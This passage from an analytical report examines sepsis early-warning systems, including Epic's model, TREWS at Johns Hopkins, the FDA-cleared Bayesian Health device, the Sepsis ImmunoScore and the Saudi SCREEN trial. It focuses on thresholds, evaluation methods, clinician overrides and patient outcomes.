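Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because the scores vary too much without one. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, 20% at MetroHealth, 15% in Oregon and 10% at Emory.

The model could not have produced a usable alert for these patients. Counting them as missed cases would lower the 60% sensitivity to 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory. The first version doesn't need a blood count in the first hour, but the researchers excluded the same patients from its results, so the comparison may slightly favour the second version.

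The harm to patients is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Someone who meets the criteria within an hour of arrival often looks ill, and the criteria are met only if a clinician orders cultures and gives antibiotics at some point. But the model may not alert for many of the patients who arrive with sepsis, which matters to a hospital that wants alerts to speed up triage. Drawing blood sooner would shorten the gap.

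### Why one threshold would not suit every hospital

If every hospital used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, Michigan would find fewer than 60% of its cases, because it needed a threshold of 14 to find 60%. Using 14 everywhere would find more cases at Emory and MetroHealth but cause many more false alerts there. Tuning adds to the problem because it in effect gives each site its own model, so a score of 25 at one hospital may not mean the same risk as 25 at another.

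Epic suggests 25 as a starting point for a hospital's first evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. As with the first version, each hospital makes the final choice.

A national sensitivity target, such as 60%, would avoid the problem of different score scales, but hospitals would still have to accept different trade-offs. We can roughly estimate these from each site's published AUROC and sepsis rate if we assume that, on a suitable scale, the scores of patients with and without sepsis form two bell curves of equal width. At 60% sensitivity, each extra case detected would bring about 14 extra false alerts at Michigan, 7 in Oregon, 9 at Emory and 13 at MetroHealth. The bell curves reproduce the measured specificities to within about two percentage points.

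If all four health systems considered a missed case as bad as ten false alerts, Oregon and Emory should therefore lower their thresholds to find more than 60% of cases, while Michigan and MetroHealth should raise theirs and find fewer than 60%.

Even a single health system may need more than one threshold. Dutta and colleagues looked for the score that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, as the Youden index does. It was 9 for all encounters and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Sepsis occurred in about 3% of all encounters and 10% of those admissions, so the cost ratio implied by the Youden index drops from 33 to 9. A threshold of 18 still flagged 36% of the admitted patients, while a threshold of 9 flagged 21% of all encounters.

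Age has a similar effect. The *Patient Versus Prediction-Level* study ran the untuned model in the background at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, with a threshold of 25:

| Age | Sepsis rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% |

Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of hospitalisations and about 60% of the false alerts. A lower threshold for younger patients and a higher one for older patients might find more cases for the same number of false alerts. The table only weakly supports this, because PPV averages over everyone above the threshold and only 54 of the youngest patients had sepsis.

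### The same model judged per patient and per prediction

The Tufts data covered 31,951 hospitalisations between August and October 2024, 3.3% of them with sepsis. The researchers evaluated the model in two ways.

| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The per-patient evaluation used each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, and every other patient's highest score over the whole stay. This makes the model look better in two ways. If a patient triggered an alert on Monday and became septic on Thursday, Monday's alert did not count as false. Patients without sepsis also stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so most of them had little time to produce a high score by chance. In the Berlin intensive-care data, stay length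 had the opposite effect.

For the per-prediction evaluation, the researchers looked at each patient every hour, starting two hours after admission. They took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results.

The Tufts method compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, which probably explains much of the low AUROC of 0.62. Scores are highest soon after arrival, and 72% of the Tufts sepsis cases began within 12 hours. Pooling all hours therefore raises a model's AUROC, because it also compares new arrivals with patients who have been in hospital for days. Other studies found much higher prediction-level AUROCs, with Dutta and colleagues measuring 0.84 with the same eight-hour horizon and Wong and colleagues measuring 0.75 to 0.85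 with a 12-hour one.

The Tufts model was also untuned, and the researchers measured organ failure with qSOFA, a three-item bedside score, whereas Wong and colleagues used the full SOFA score. We therefore can't treat 0.62 as the model's usual performance. The low PPV is more consistent across the studies. In the four-system validation, it was 3% to 5% for sepsis within 12 hours.

### What an eight-hour silencing period changes

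Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silencing period and found a result similar to that of the four-hour period in Berlin. Total alerts fell greatly at all four systems, but the PPV remained low.

Silencing alerts can also hide that a patient is getting worse. If a nurse responds to an alert at noon and finds nothing wrong, an eight-hour silencing period will block further alerts until eight in the evening, even if the patient deteriorates at three. The Tufts researchers think this happens often, because patients who later become septic tend to trigger early alerts that suppress the more useful ones. When they applied an eight-hour silencing period, the average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

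That drop probably overstates the harm from silencing alerts. Silencing affects the highest-risk patients most, because many of them have just triggered an alert, and the remaining scores rank patients less accurately. But a nurse who visited a patient an hour ago still knows about that patient. A better test would count the septic patients who had no alert in the last few hours before onset and were not already receiving treatment.

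A hospital could reduce the danger by letting another large rise in the score trigger an alert during the silent period. It could also let the nurse who dismisses an alert choose when alerts can resume, since two hours may suit one patient and 12 another.

Silencing also does little to reduce alerts right after admission, when they were most frequent at all four systems in the validation. At Tufts, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% afterwards. Raising the threshold for newly admitted patients would reduce these early alerts, but it might remove the ones most likely to be correct, because the PPV at Tufts was highest at the start of the stay and then fell sharply.

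### Matching the figure to the decision

Wong and colleagues report how many scores above the threshold staff would have to deal with to find one case of sepsis. The number depends on how soon after the score sepsis must occur to count, and each figure suits a different use of the alert.

| Use of the alert | Figure to look at | Result at the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Put the patient on a watch list for the whole stay | Encounter-level PPV | 4 to 8 patients per case |
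| Have the team review the patient during the next shift | Scores above the threshold per case within 12 hours | 21 to 35 |
| Send a nurse to the bedside now | Scores above the threshold per case within 4 hours | 24 to 69 |

The last two rows count scores, and a nurse does not have to visit separately for each one. A patient who stays above the threshold produces four scores an hour, so 35 scores could come from one patient over about nine hours or from 35 patients who each crossed the threshold once, which would be very different amounts of work.

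A hospital therefore cannot work out how many nurses it needs from any of the published figures. To find out, it has to run the model silently, apply the threshold and silencing period it plans to use, and count the alerts that each unit would receive per shift. It can also use this run to check how many of the true alerts would have come before clinicians acted.

The evaluation method also matters when a hospital compares two models' AUROCs. If one vendor reports 0.86 per patient and another reports 0.75 per prediction, their models might be equally good.

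Dutta and colleagues also calculated decision curves for the second version. The model had a positive net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, which apply when a false alert does little harm compared with a missed case. The PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold. The model may therefore be good enough to prompt a nurse's check, but a high score alone would not justify an intervention that harms patients without sepsis as much as it helps patients with it.

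### How many hospitals test models on their own patients

In April 2026, TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* described a review of 22 outside studies in which the Epic Sepsis Model had an average AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of those studies concerned its first-generation models, and that it advises customers to validate models locally, as the review recommended.

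Many hospitals do not evaluate all their predictive models on local data. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) summarises Nong and colleagues' analysis of a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on local data, and only 44% had checked for bias. *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to report local testing than those that used one from their record vendor.

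The share of users who had tested all or most of their models for accuracy has since risen, from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Among customers of the leading record vendor, the share was 80%. In multi-hospital systems, 76% of hospitals had done this testing, compared with 41% of independent hospitals.

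These answers are of little use for setting sepsis thresholds. The survey grouped all predictive models together, including those for billing and scheduling. It also accepted tests on data from the "hospital or health system", so a community hospital could answer yes because a teaching hospital in the same group had run the test. One person usually answered for the whole hospital and did not always know much about the models. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report that 16.8% of hospitals in 2024 were unsure who had developed their models.

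Small hospitals also struggle to measure sensitivity precisely because they have few sepsis cases. A hospital with 100 cases in its test data could measure a sensitivity of 60% only to within about ten percentage points either way. With 25 cases, the margin would be nearly 20 points. The hospital could run the silent test for longer or pool its data with that of similar hospitals, but pooling would hide some of the local differences that the test is meant to find.

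## TREWS at Johns Hopkins: a fixed sensitivity target and recorded overrides

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) prompts clinicians at Johns Hopkins to enter, for each alert, whether they think the patient has sepsis. Researchers can later compare these answers with the patient's record, whereas the Michigan researchers could only estimate how clinicians would have responded to the first Epic model's alerts.

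Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, analysed the answers recorded at two academic and three community hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. In that time, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters, of which 9,805 (2.1%) involved sepsis.

### One model, five thresholds

All five hospitals used the same model and parameters, but each had its own threshold. Before launching TREWS at a hospital, the team ran the model on that hospital's past records and picked the threshold that would have caught 80% of sepsis cases. The model then ran silently while the team watched how many alerts it would produce for different groups of patients. A few users then tried it before it went live in the emergency department and all inpatient units.

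In live use, TREWS's sensitivity stayed close to its target: it flagged 8,033 of the 9,805 sepsis cases (82%). It also flagged 23,558 patients without sepsis, about 5% of all patients without it, which meant about three false alerts for each true one.

As with the second Epic model, a shared sensitivity target implies a different cost ratio at each hospital. Under the same bell-curve assumption, lowering the threshold slightly from the five hospitals' combined operating point would add about 19 false alerts for each extra case found.

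TREWS shows an alert as an icon beside the patient's name in the clinician's list, rather than as a pop-up or pager message. Clicking the icon opens a page with the measurements behind the alert, the estimated risk and the state of any sepsis treatment. Clinicians don't have to respond, but Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, describe three ways they can: confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives. Pausing works like a silencing period that the clinician starts. A false alert wastes less of a doctor's time as an icon than as a pop-up, which justifies a lower threshold, but the icon helps only if somebody looks at the list.

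At the first hospital to use it, TREWS also held back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, because clinicians wanted something they could verify at the bedside. This shortens lead time and makes TREWS closer to a detector of sepsis than a forecast of it. It probably reduces measured sensitivity only a little, since organ dysfunction is part of the definition of sepsis and an alert did not have to come before onset to count toward the 82% figure.

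That makes comparisons with other models difficult. By the researchers' criteria, 25% of the patients TREWS flagged had sepsis. The second Epic model had a PPV of 13% to 26% at a sensitivity of only 60%, but Wong and colleagues counted only alerts before onset. Henry and colleagues make a less fair comparison between the first Epic model's "precision of 2.4%" and the one in three TREWS alerts that clinicians confirmed. The Epic figure counts repeated alerts and requires sepsis to follow within a day, while the TREWS figure counts each patient once. The first Epic model's PPV at Michigan was 12% when each patient was counted once.

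### What clinicians did with 31,591 alerts

Clinicians eventually evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Neither percentage measures how often the clinicians were right. Henry and colleagues also report the figures for patients whom their criteria later identified as septic. Subtracting those figures from the totals gives the rest of this table.

| Clinician's response | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
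|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
| Never evaluated | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 |
| Total | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |

Of the 17,599 alerts that clinicians dismissed, 87% were for patients without sepsis, so most overrides were correct. A hospital that judged its staff by how rarely they dismissed alerts would push them to treat thousands of people for sepsis they did not have.

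The other 2,215 dismissals look like errors, and they outnumber the 1,772 septic patients whom TREWS failed to flag. If the hospitals had lowered their thresholds to catch half of those 1,772 patients, the total number of alerts would have roughly doubled on the bell-curve assumption, with about 33 more false alerts for each additional case. Helping clinicians recognise sepsis in the patients TREWS had already flagged might have found as many cases without any new alerts. But many of the dismissed patients were treated anyway, so neither 2,215 nor 1,772 is a count of patients harmed.

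Clinicians also confirmed sepsis in 5,256 patients who did not meet the researchers' criteria, a quarter of the false alerts they evaluated. Some of these patients may have had sepsis that the criteria missed, since physicians in the study by Rhee and colleagues agreed poorly with one another. In other cases the alert may have persuaded a doctor to treat a patient who did not need treatment. Henry and colleagues did not measure unnecessary antibiotic use, so it is still unknown how much harm a false TREWS alert does, and setting a threshold requires weighing that harm against the harm of a missed case.

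The table also helps show whether staff ignore true and false alerts equally often, a question the threshold calculations left open. Within three hours, clinicians had evaluated 74% of the true alerts and 72% of the false ones, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing which icons to click. They did much better once they had opened the page and considered the patient, dismissing 29% of the true alerts and 75% of the false ones. So if clinicians opened fewer alerts because there were too many, they would probably skip true ones almost as often as false ones.

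TREWS produced an average of about 13 alerts per hospital per day across the five Johns Hopkins hospitals, which went live on different dates. The 1,965 clinicians who used the TREWS page entered an average of 14 evaluations each over the study, although emergency doctors must have entered far more. Henry and colleagues note that clinicians typically respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts from comparable systems. The low volume probably explains much of why TREWS did better, along with the page's design and the training that came with it. The first hospital had previously used a rule-based pop-up, which it switched off when TREWS arrived. In interviews by Henry and colleagues, one physician called the pop-up "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

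The 89% figure is also generous because it has no time limit. It counts an evaluation made the next morning, although sepsis guidelines sometimes call for antibiotics within an hour. Clinicians evaluated 53% of alerts within an hour and 73% within three.

### Which true alerts clinicians dismissed

To study mistaken dismissals, Henry and colleagues looked only at patients for whom the alert could have mattered and the diagnosis was fairly certain. These patients met the sepsis criteria, had no antibiotic order before the alert, received antibiotics within 24 hours after it, and stayed on them for at least four days or until they died or left for a hospice or another acute hospital. Clinicians evaluated 2,463 alerts for these patients within three hours and dismissed 712, or 29%.

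The researchers then looked for factors associated with evaluating an alert promptly and with dismissing it. In the table, a ratio of 1.20 means that the response was 20% more likely when the factor was present, after adjusting for the other factors. An asterisk marks a ratio that chance could explain.

| Factor | Evaluated within 3 hours | Dismissed despite sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician works in the emergency department | 1.22 | 0.47 |
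| Clinician evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 | 0.66 |
| Patient over 70 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| High acute severity of illness | 0.97* | 1.46 |
| Few typical signs of sepsis | 0.99* | 1.28 |
| Many alerts on the unit in the past day | 0.94 | 1.01* |
| Alert between 3 pm and 11 pm | 0.98* | 1.20 |
| Alert between 11 pm and 7 am | 1.01* | 1.19 |

The patient's condition had little effect on whether clinicians opened the alert, but it considerably affected what they decided. They were more likely to dismiss the alert when the patient had at most one of three typical signs (raised lactate, an abnormal white-cell count and an abnormal temperature). This is a problem for alerts, because doctors are most likely to overlook patients without the typical signs, and a second opinion is most useful for those patients. Very ill patients posed a different problem, because they often have another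 condition that could explain their abnormal readings, and a doctor who has found one explanation may stop looking for a second.

The finding about evening and night shifts is weaker than it looks. The adjusted ratio for the day shift was also above 1, at 1.12. Three shifts that cover the whole day cannot each have more dismissals than the other two, so the adjusted ratios can't be straightforward comparisons between shifts. In the unadjusted figures, only the night shift had clearly more dismissals, by 15%. Henry and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads on the later shifts may make dismissing an alert seem quicker than completing the page.

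Heavy recent alert volume reduced prompt evaluation by 6%. That fits the research on bedside monitors, but the effect is small, and the threshold for "heavy" was low, requiring only more than two alerts in the past 24 hours and more than was usual for the unit. The number of new admissions had no detectable effect, which is slight evidence against workload being the whole explanation. Heavy alert volume did not make clinicians more likely to dismiss an alert once they had opened it.

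Some of the 712 dismissals may not have been mistakes. Doctors record on the page whether the patient has sepsis now, and a doctor could correctly answer no at noon about a patient who met the criteria at 6 p.m. A doctor might also dismiss the label of sepsis while treating the patient's pneumonia. The selection also leaves out the dismissals likely to do the most harm, those where a septic patient received no antibiotics for more than a day after the alert.

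A hospital could get more from these records by having someone review a sample of dismissed alerts and tell the clinicians what happened to those patients. In the interviews, clinicians said that seeing sepsis in a patient whose alert they had dismissed might convince them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared.

### Did confirming the alert save lives?

HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022) reported the outcome study, in which Roy Adams and colleagues followed 590,736 patients monitored by TREWS at the same five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before receiving antibiotics. Among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, 14.6% died in hospital, compared with 19.2% of the rest. After adjustment for presentation and severity of illness, the difference was 3.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval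 from 1.7 to 5.1. If confirmation caused the whole difference, it prevented one death for every 30 patients.

Every patient in this comparison had an alert. The second group consists of patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed or did not evaluate in time. The study therefore compares outcomes according to whether a doctor promptly agreed with TREWS, but a hospital deciding whether to install TREWS needs to know whether patients do better with alerts than without them. A doctor who promptly confirmed sepsis after an alert might have recognised it just as early without one. It is easy to lose this distinction when summarising the study. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an article on why accurate models fail in practice, describes the work as a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced mortality, although nobody assigned patients to groups.

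The comparison is open to confounding because clinicians more often dismissed alerts about the most acutely ill patients, who were more likely to die whatever anyone did. Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity and presentation, which reduced the mortality gap from 4.6 points to 3.3. They also excluded patients who were already on antibiotics when the alert came. Some of the confounding worked against TREWS, since clinicians confirmed alerts more readily for patients over 70, and older patients die more often.

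By a standard formula, a hidden factor could explain the entire adjusted difference if it made both death and non-confirmation about 1.8 times as likely, beyond anything the adjustment had captured. That is a strong factor, but Henry and colleagues found one about as strong for dismissal, since clinicians outside the emergency department were roughly twice as likely to dismiss a true alert. Patients who develop sepsis on a ward also tend to have a worse outlook than those who arrive with it. Emergency doctors who answer alerts promptly may also do other things promptly. If the adjustment only partly captured these factors, they explain some of the 3.3-point difference.

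Antibiotic timing gives another check on the mortality finding. After adjustment, patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner after the alert than the other patients. In the Michigan data from 67 hospitals, mortality differed by 2.1 percentage points between patients with timely and delayed antibiotics. Ordering antibiotics less than two hours sooner could possibly reduce mortality by 3.3 points, particularly in a group with higher mortality than most, but that would be at the high end. The antibiotic finding has the same weakness as the mortality finding, because a doctor who is sure a patient has sepsis will both confirm the alert and order the drugs.

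So the study is good evidence that prompt agreement with the alert is associated with better care, but weak evidence that the alert itself led to 3.3 fewer deaths per hundred patients. Comparing wards with and without alerts, as researchers in Saudi Arabia did, would answer the hospital's question more directly.

The people who produced this evidence also had money at stake. Bayesian Health, a New York company, sells TREWS under licence from Johns Hopkins. Katharine Henry, Suchi Saria and the university are entitled to a share of the revenue, and Saria founded the company and owns part of it, according to the disclosures in Henry and colleagues. The university reviewed and approved the arrangement. These financial interests are a reason to want results from hospitals and researchers without a stake, though they don't make the alert counts wrong.

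### Cleveland Clinic's own figures

Cleveland Clinic, a large health system based in Ohio, has invested in Bayesian Health. In a press release, Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that 13 of its hospitals were using the company's software and that more would follow. It reported that, in a pilot covering more than 3,330 patients at Fairview Hospital, the software produced a tenth as many false alerts as an older alert based on signs of inflammation and organ failure, identified 46% more cases, and flagged seven times as many cases before antibiotics were given.

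These are large improvements, and the last is the most relevant to patients. But all three are ratios, and the release doesn't give the underlying numbers. A 46% increase could mean that sensitivity rose from 30% to 44% or from 60% to 88%. The tenfold fall in false alerts also depends on how bad the old alert was. The figures support replacing the old alert at Fairview, but another hospital can't use them to estimate how many false alerts to expect.

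### What the FDA's clearance established

On 30 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Bayesian Health's version of TREWS through the 510(k) process, under the name Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. This process requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not to prove that patients live longer.

The company's summary, which the FDA (2026) published with its clearance letter, describes a test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Software first screened out patients with no sign of infection or related organ dysfunction, and physicians then decided which of the others had sepsis and when it began. They found 233 cases, or 3%. The company's goal, set in advance, was for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity.

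| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, per encounter | 79.4% (185 of 233) | 74.2% to 84.6% | Missed |
| Specificity, per encounter | 89.5% (6,715 of 7,499) | 88.8% to 90.2% | Met |
| PPV, per flag | 11.7% (221 of 1,895) | 10.0% to 13.2% | None stated |

The summary calls the first two measures positive and negative percent agreement because the standard of comparison is physicians' judgement rather than a definitive test. *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, a reference page from the consultancy Innolitics, repeats all three results accurately.

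The device missed its sensitivity goal by a clear margin. With only 233 cases, it would have had to flag about 198 of them, or 85%, for the confidence interval to stay above 80%. If the company used the same target as at Johns Hopkins and set the threshold for 80% sensitivity, the device was likely to fail, because the test in effect required 85%. It could have passed with a lower threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, finding the 13 additional cases would have meant flagging about 330 more patients without sepsis, or roughly 25 for each additional case. Whether that would have been a better device depends on the cost ratio, which a goal for sensitivity alone does not take into account.

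The FDA cleared the device anyway on the "totality of device performance", including the PPV per flag. At that PPV, the device raises between seven and eight false flags for every true one. Per encounter, it flagged 185 patients correctly and 784 wrongly in the same data, a PPV of about 19%. The PPV per flag is lower because some patients triggered several flags. In that calculation, a flag on a septic patient also counts as false if it came more than 24 hours from onset.

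Patients without sepsis triggered flags in 10.5% of encounters, compared with 5.1% at Johns Hopkins, at a similar sensitivity. The patients and the method of deciding who had sepsis were different, so the software has not necessarily got worse. But the new figures come from physicians' review of individual charts against goals set beforehand, and a hospital considering the product should plan with them rather than the earlier ones.

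CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that the system flags sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it. That figure describes the earliest alert, which may be far from typical. The clearance covers sepsis developing within 24 hours, and the test counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after onset, so a flag ten hours after the patient became septic counted as correct. The sensitivity of 79.4% measures how often the device flagged septic patients within that window, and the summary does not report how often it did so before clinicians suspected sepsis.

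### Four risk bands instead of one threshold

The device the FDA used for comparison, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, works quite differently. In April 2024 it became the first product the FDA authorised in a new category of software for predicting or diagnosing sepsis. It gives a single result on request, like a laboratory test, for patients whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. It uses up to 22 measurements, including two blood markers of inflammation that hospitals do not routinely test. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the product is not for use as a continuous alert.

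The ImmunoScore places each patient in one of four bands. Prenosis chose the three boundaries between them in three different ways:

- It set the boundary between low and medium for high sensitivity while accepting that half of patients without sepsis would fall above it. About half of such patients already received antibiotics within three hours of a blood culture, so the boundary matches the overtreatment in current practice.
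- The boundary between medium and high balances sensitivity and specificity.
- The boundary between high and very high picks out the 5% of patients with the highest scores.

The results below cover 698 patients with a score. A majority of three physicians decided whether each patient had sepsis. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Band | Score | Patients | With sepsis | Patients without sepsis for each one with it |
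|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 12.2 | 232 | 7 (3%) | 32 |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 20 (13%) | 6.9 |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 101 (37%) | 1.7 |
| Very high | 87.2 and above | 33 | 23 (70%) | 0.4 |

A doctor needs the last column to apply a cost ratio. A doctor who considers one untreated case as bad as five unnecessary courses of antibiotics should treat the high and very high bands. With a ratio of ten, treating the medium band would be worthwhile too. A blood test or a second look an hour later does less harm than antibiotics, so the doctor with a ratio of five might reasonably choose one of these for the medium band and give antibiotics only in the high and very high bands. This resembles Pauker and Kassirer's scheme of two thresholds with testing in between. A single alert doesn't distinguish a patient just above the threshold from one far above it.

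Bands also have drawbacks. The high band stretches from 30.6 to 87.2 and contains 40% of the patients, whose risks must vary widely. Setting the boundaries involves weighing missed cases against false alarms, just as setting a single threshold does. Matching the lowest boundary to current prescribing makes sense only if doctors' current rate of overtreatment is about right, but reducing that rate might be one reason to buy the test. In the validation study, 59% of patients without sepsis scored above that boundary, more than the intended 50%.

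Doctors also cannot read the score as a probability. According to the FDA summary, a score of 20 does not mean a 20% risk. In the very high band, for example, all scores were above 87, but only 70% of patients had sepsis.

The FDA judged the two products equivalent despite a large difference in their patients. Treating the ImmunoScore's high and very high bands as positive gives a sensitivity of 82%, close to that of the Bayesian Health device, and a PPV of 40%, compared with 19% for the Bayesian Health device. The PPV is higher because sepsis was more common among the ImmunoScore patients, 22% of whom had it. The ImmunoScore's false-positive rate was 34%, more than three times the Bayesian Health device's 10.5%. But its patients were all suspected of having sepsis, and identifying the septic patients in that group is much harder than identifying them among all emergency department patients,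 so these figures don't show which software would do better on the same patients.

### Are sepsis alerts still regulated devices?

Many sepsis alerts have reached hospitals as features of a health-record system, without this kind of clearance. Whether they need it depends on the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law that exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition for the exemption is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

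The FDA's 2022 guidance on this law said that software for time-critical decisions did not qualify for the exemption, because people in a hurry tend to accept what a computer suggests. That rule appeared to include sepsis alerts. New guidance in January 2026 dropped the explicit wording on time-critical decisions, and people now disagree about whether sepsis alerts are still regulated devices.

These alerts may be exempt because the FDA has removed the clearest statement against exempting them. An alert that displays the abnormal readings behind it and leaves the decision to a doctor could then qualify like any other decision support. But the law has not changed, and guidance is not binding in the way a law or regulation is. The category that the FDA created for the ImmunoScore still exists, and its definition allows such software to contain alarms. The agency placed the Bayesian Health device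 in that category three months after issuing the new guidance. This is only weak evidence about other products, because the company had applied in 2025 and may have wanted clearance for commercial reasons even if it didn't need it.

Whether TREWS meets the condition depends on what counts as reviewing the basis for an alert. The TREWS page lists the measurements used in the score and stars the most important. But in interviews by Henry and colleagues, clinicians had little time to explore such features, and some wrongly believed that the model simply checked whether readings had crossed fixed limits. They trusted TREWS because of experience, colleagues' recommendations and published studies, and they checked its alerts by examining the patient. A doctor who does that is exercising independent judgement about the patient, but it is harder to argue that the doctor has reviewed how the software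 combined the 115 inputs of the cleared version. On a strict reading of the condition, a starred list of measurements would not be enough.

The answer affects who can change the threshold. The cleared device shows a flag that reads "Sepsis Risk High", and its sensitivity and specificity were tested at the threshold that triggers that flag. The FDA's letter refers the company to guidance on when a software change requires a new submission, and a different threshold could well be such a change. The company must also monitor the device's performance after sale. If the alert were exempt, the vendor and the hospital could choose any threshold, as Epic's customers have done. The hospital could then fit the threshold to its own patients and staff, but nobody outside would check whether it had tested the result.

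## Sepsis alerts tested on patient outcomes: Saudi Arabia, Thailand and San Diego

The benefit of a true alert and the harm of a false one determine the threshold, but accuracy studies measure neither. Researchers have to compare patients' outcomes with and without alerts, and most have done this by comparing a hospital before and after it switched its alerts on. Trials in Saudi Arabia and Thailand were randomised, which gives stronger evidence.

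### A simple rule on Saudi wards

The SCREEN trial covered 60,055 ward admissions at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. It tested alerts based on the qSOFA score, a simple rule rather than a learned model. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) set out the rule in the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. A patient gets one point each for systolic blood pressure of 100 or below, 22 or more breaths a minute, and reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours trigger an alert.

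The alert prompted the bedside nurse to notify a doctor, and the doctor to record whether the patient had sepsis. It also went to the charge nurse's handheld device. The system then sent no further alerts for that patient for 24 hours if the doctor answered yes, or 12 hours if the answer was no.

At first, the software ran the rule and logged the results on every ward, but staff couldn't see the alerts. Every two months, another randomly chosen group of five wards began to see them, until every ward did. This is called a stepped-wedge design, and it suits a hospital that intends to introduce a system everywhere anyway. Because of the pandemic, the researchers had to lengthen two of the periods and drop data from wards that became intensive care units.

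When the alerts were visible, 14.6% of patients triggered at least one, compared with 17.6% when they were hidden. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive-care trials, lists the outcomes. A ratio below 1 favours the visible alerts.

| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
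| Emergency call for a cardiac arrest or similar collapse | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| Call to the rapid response team | 4.8% | 4.3% | 0.96 (0.89 to 1.04) |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13) |
| Mechanical ventilation | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.93 (0.84 to 1.03) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney support | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
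| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| New multidrug-resistant organism | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |

*C. difficile* is a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, so it is one of the table's more direct measures of overtreatment.

### Did the Saudi alerts save lives?

The lower mortality appears only after adjustment. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls the benefit minuscule and argues that the trial should not change hospital systems. But the unadjusted figures are a poor guide in this design, because patients with visible alerts entered the trial later on average. More of them had COVID-19 on admission (11.8% compared with 5.2%) or a weakened immune system (22.7% compared with 15.8%), and having sicker patients in the later periods could hide a real benefit. The adjusted result, however,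 depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

One way to check the result is to compare it with the change in treatment. The trial reported one death avoided for every 206 patients screened. Since 14.6% of patients triggered an alert, that is one death avoided for every 30 patients with an alert, or about 3.3 per 100. Among these patients, 81% started new antibiotics during their ward stay when staff could see the alert and 72% when they could not, a difference of about 9 per 100. If the extra antibiotics explained the benefit, more than one in three of the extra courses would have prevented a death.

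Other changes may have helped too. The share of patients who received intravenous fluids within 12 hours rose from 7% to 14%, and some patients probably got their antibiotics sooner or had a nurse watching them more closely. But a 15% fall in deaths across whole wards seems too large for changes of this size, so the true effect is probably smaller. The trial also counted anyone who left hospital before day 90 as alive, even if they later died at home.

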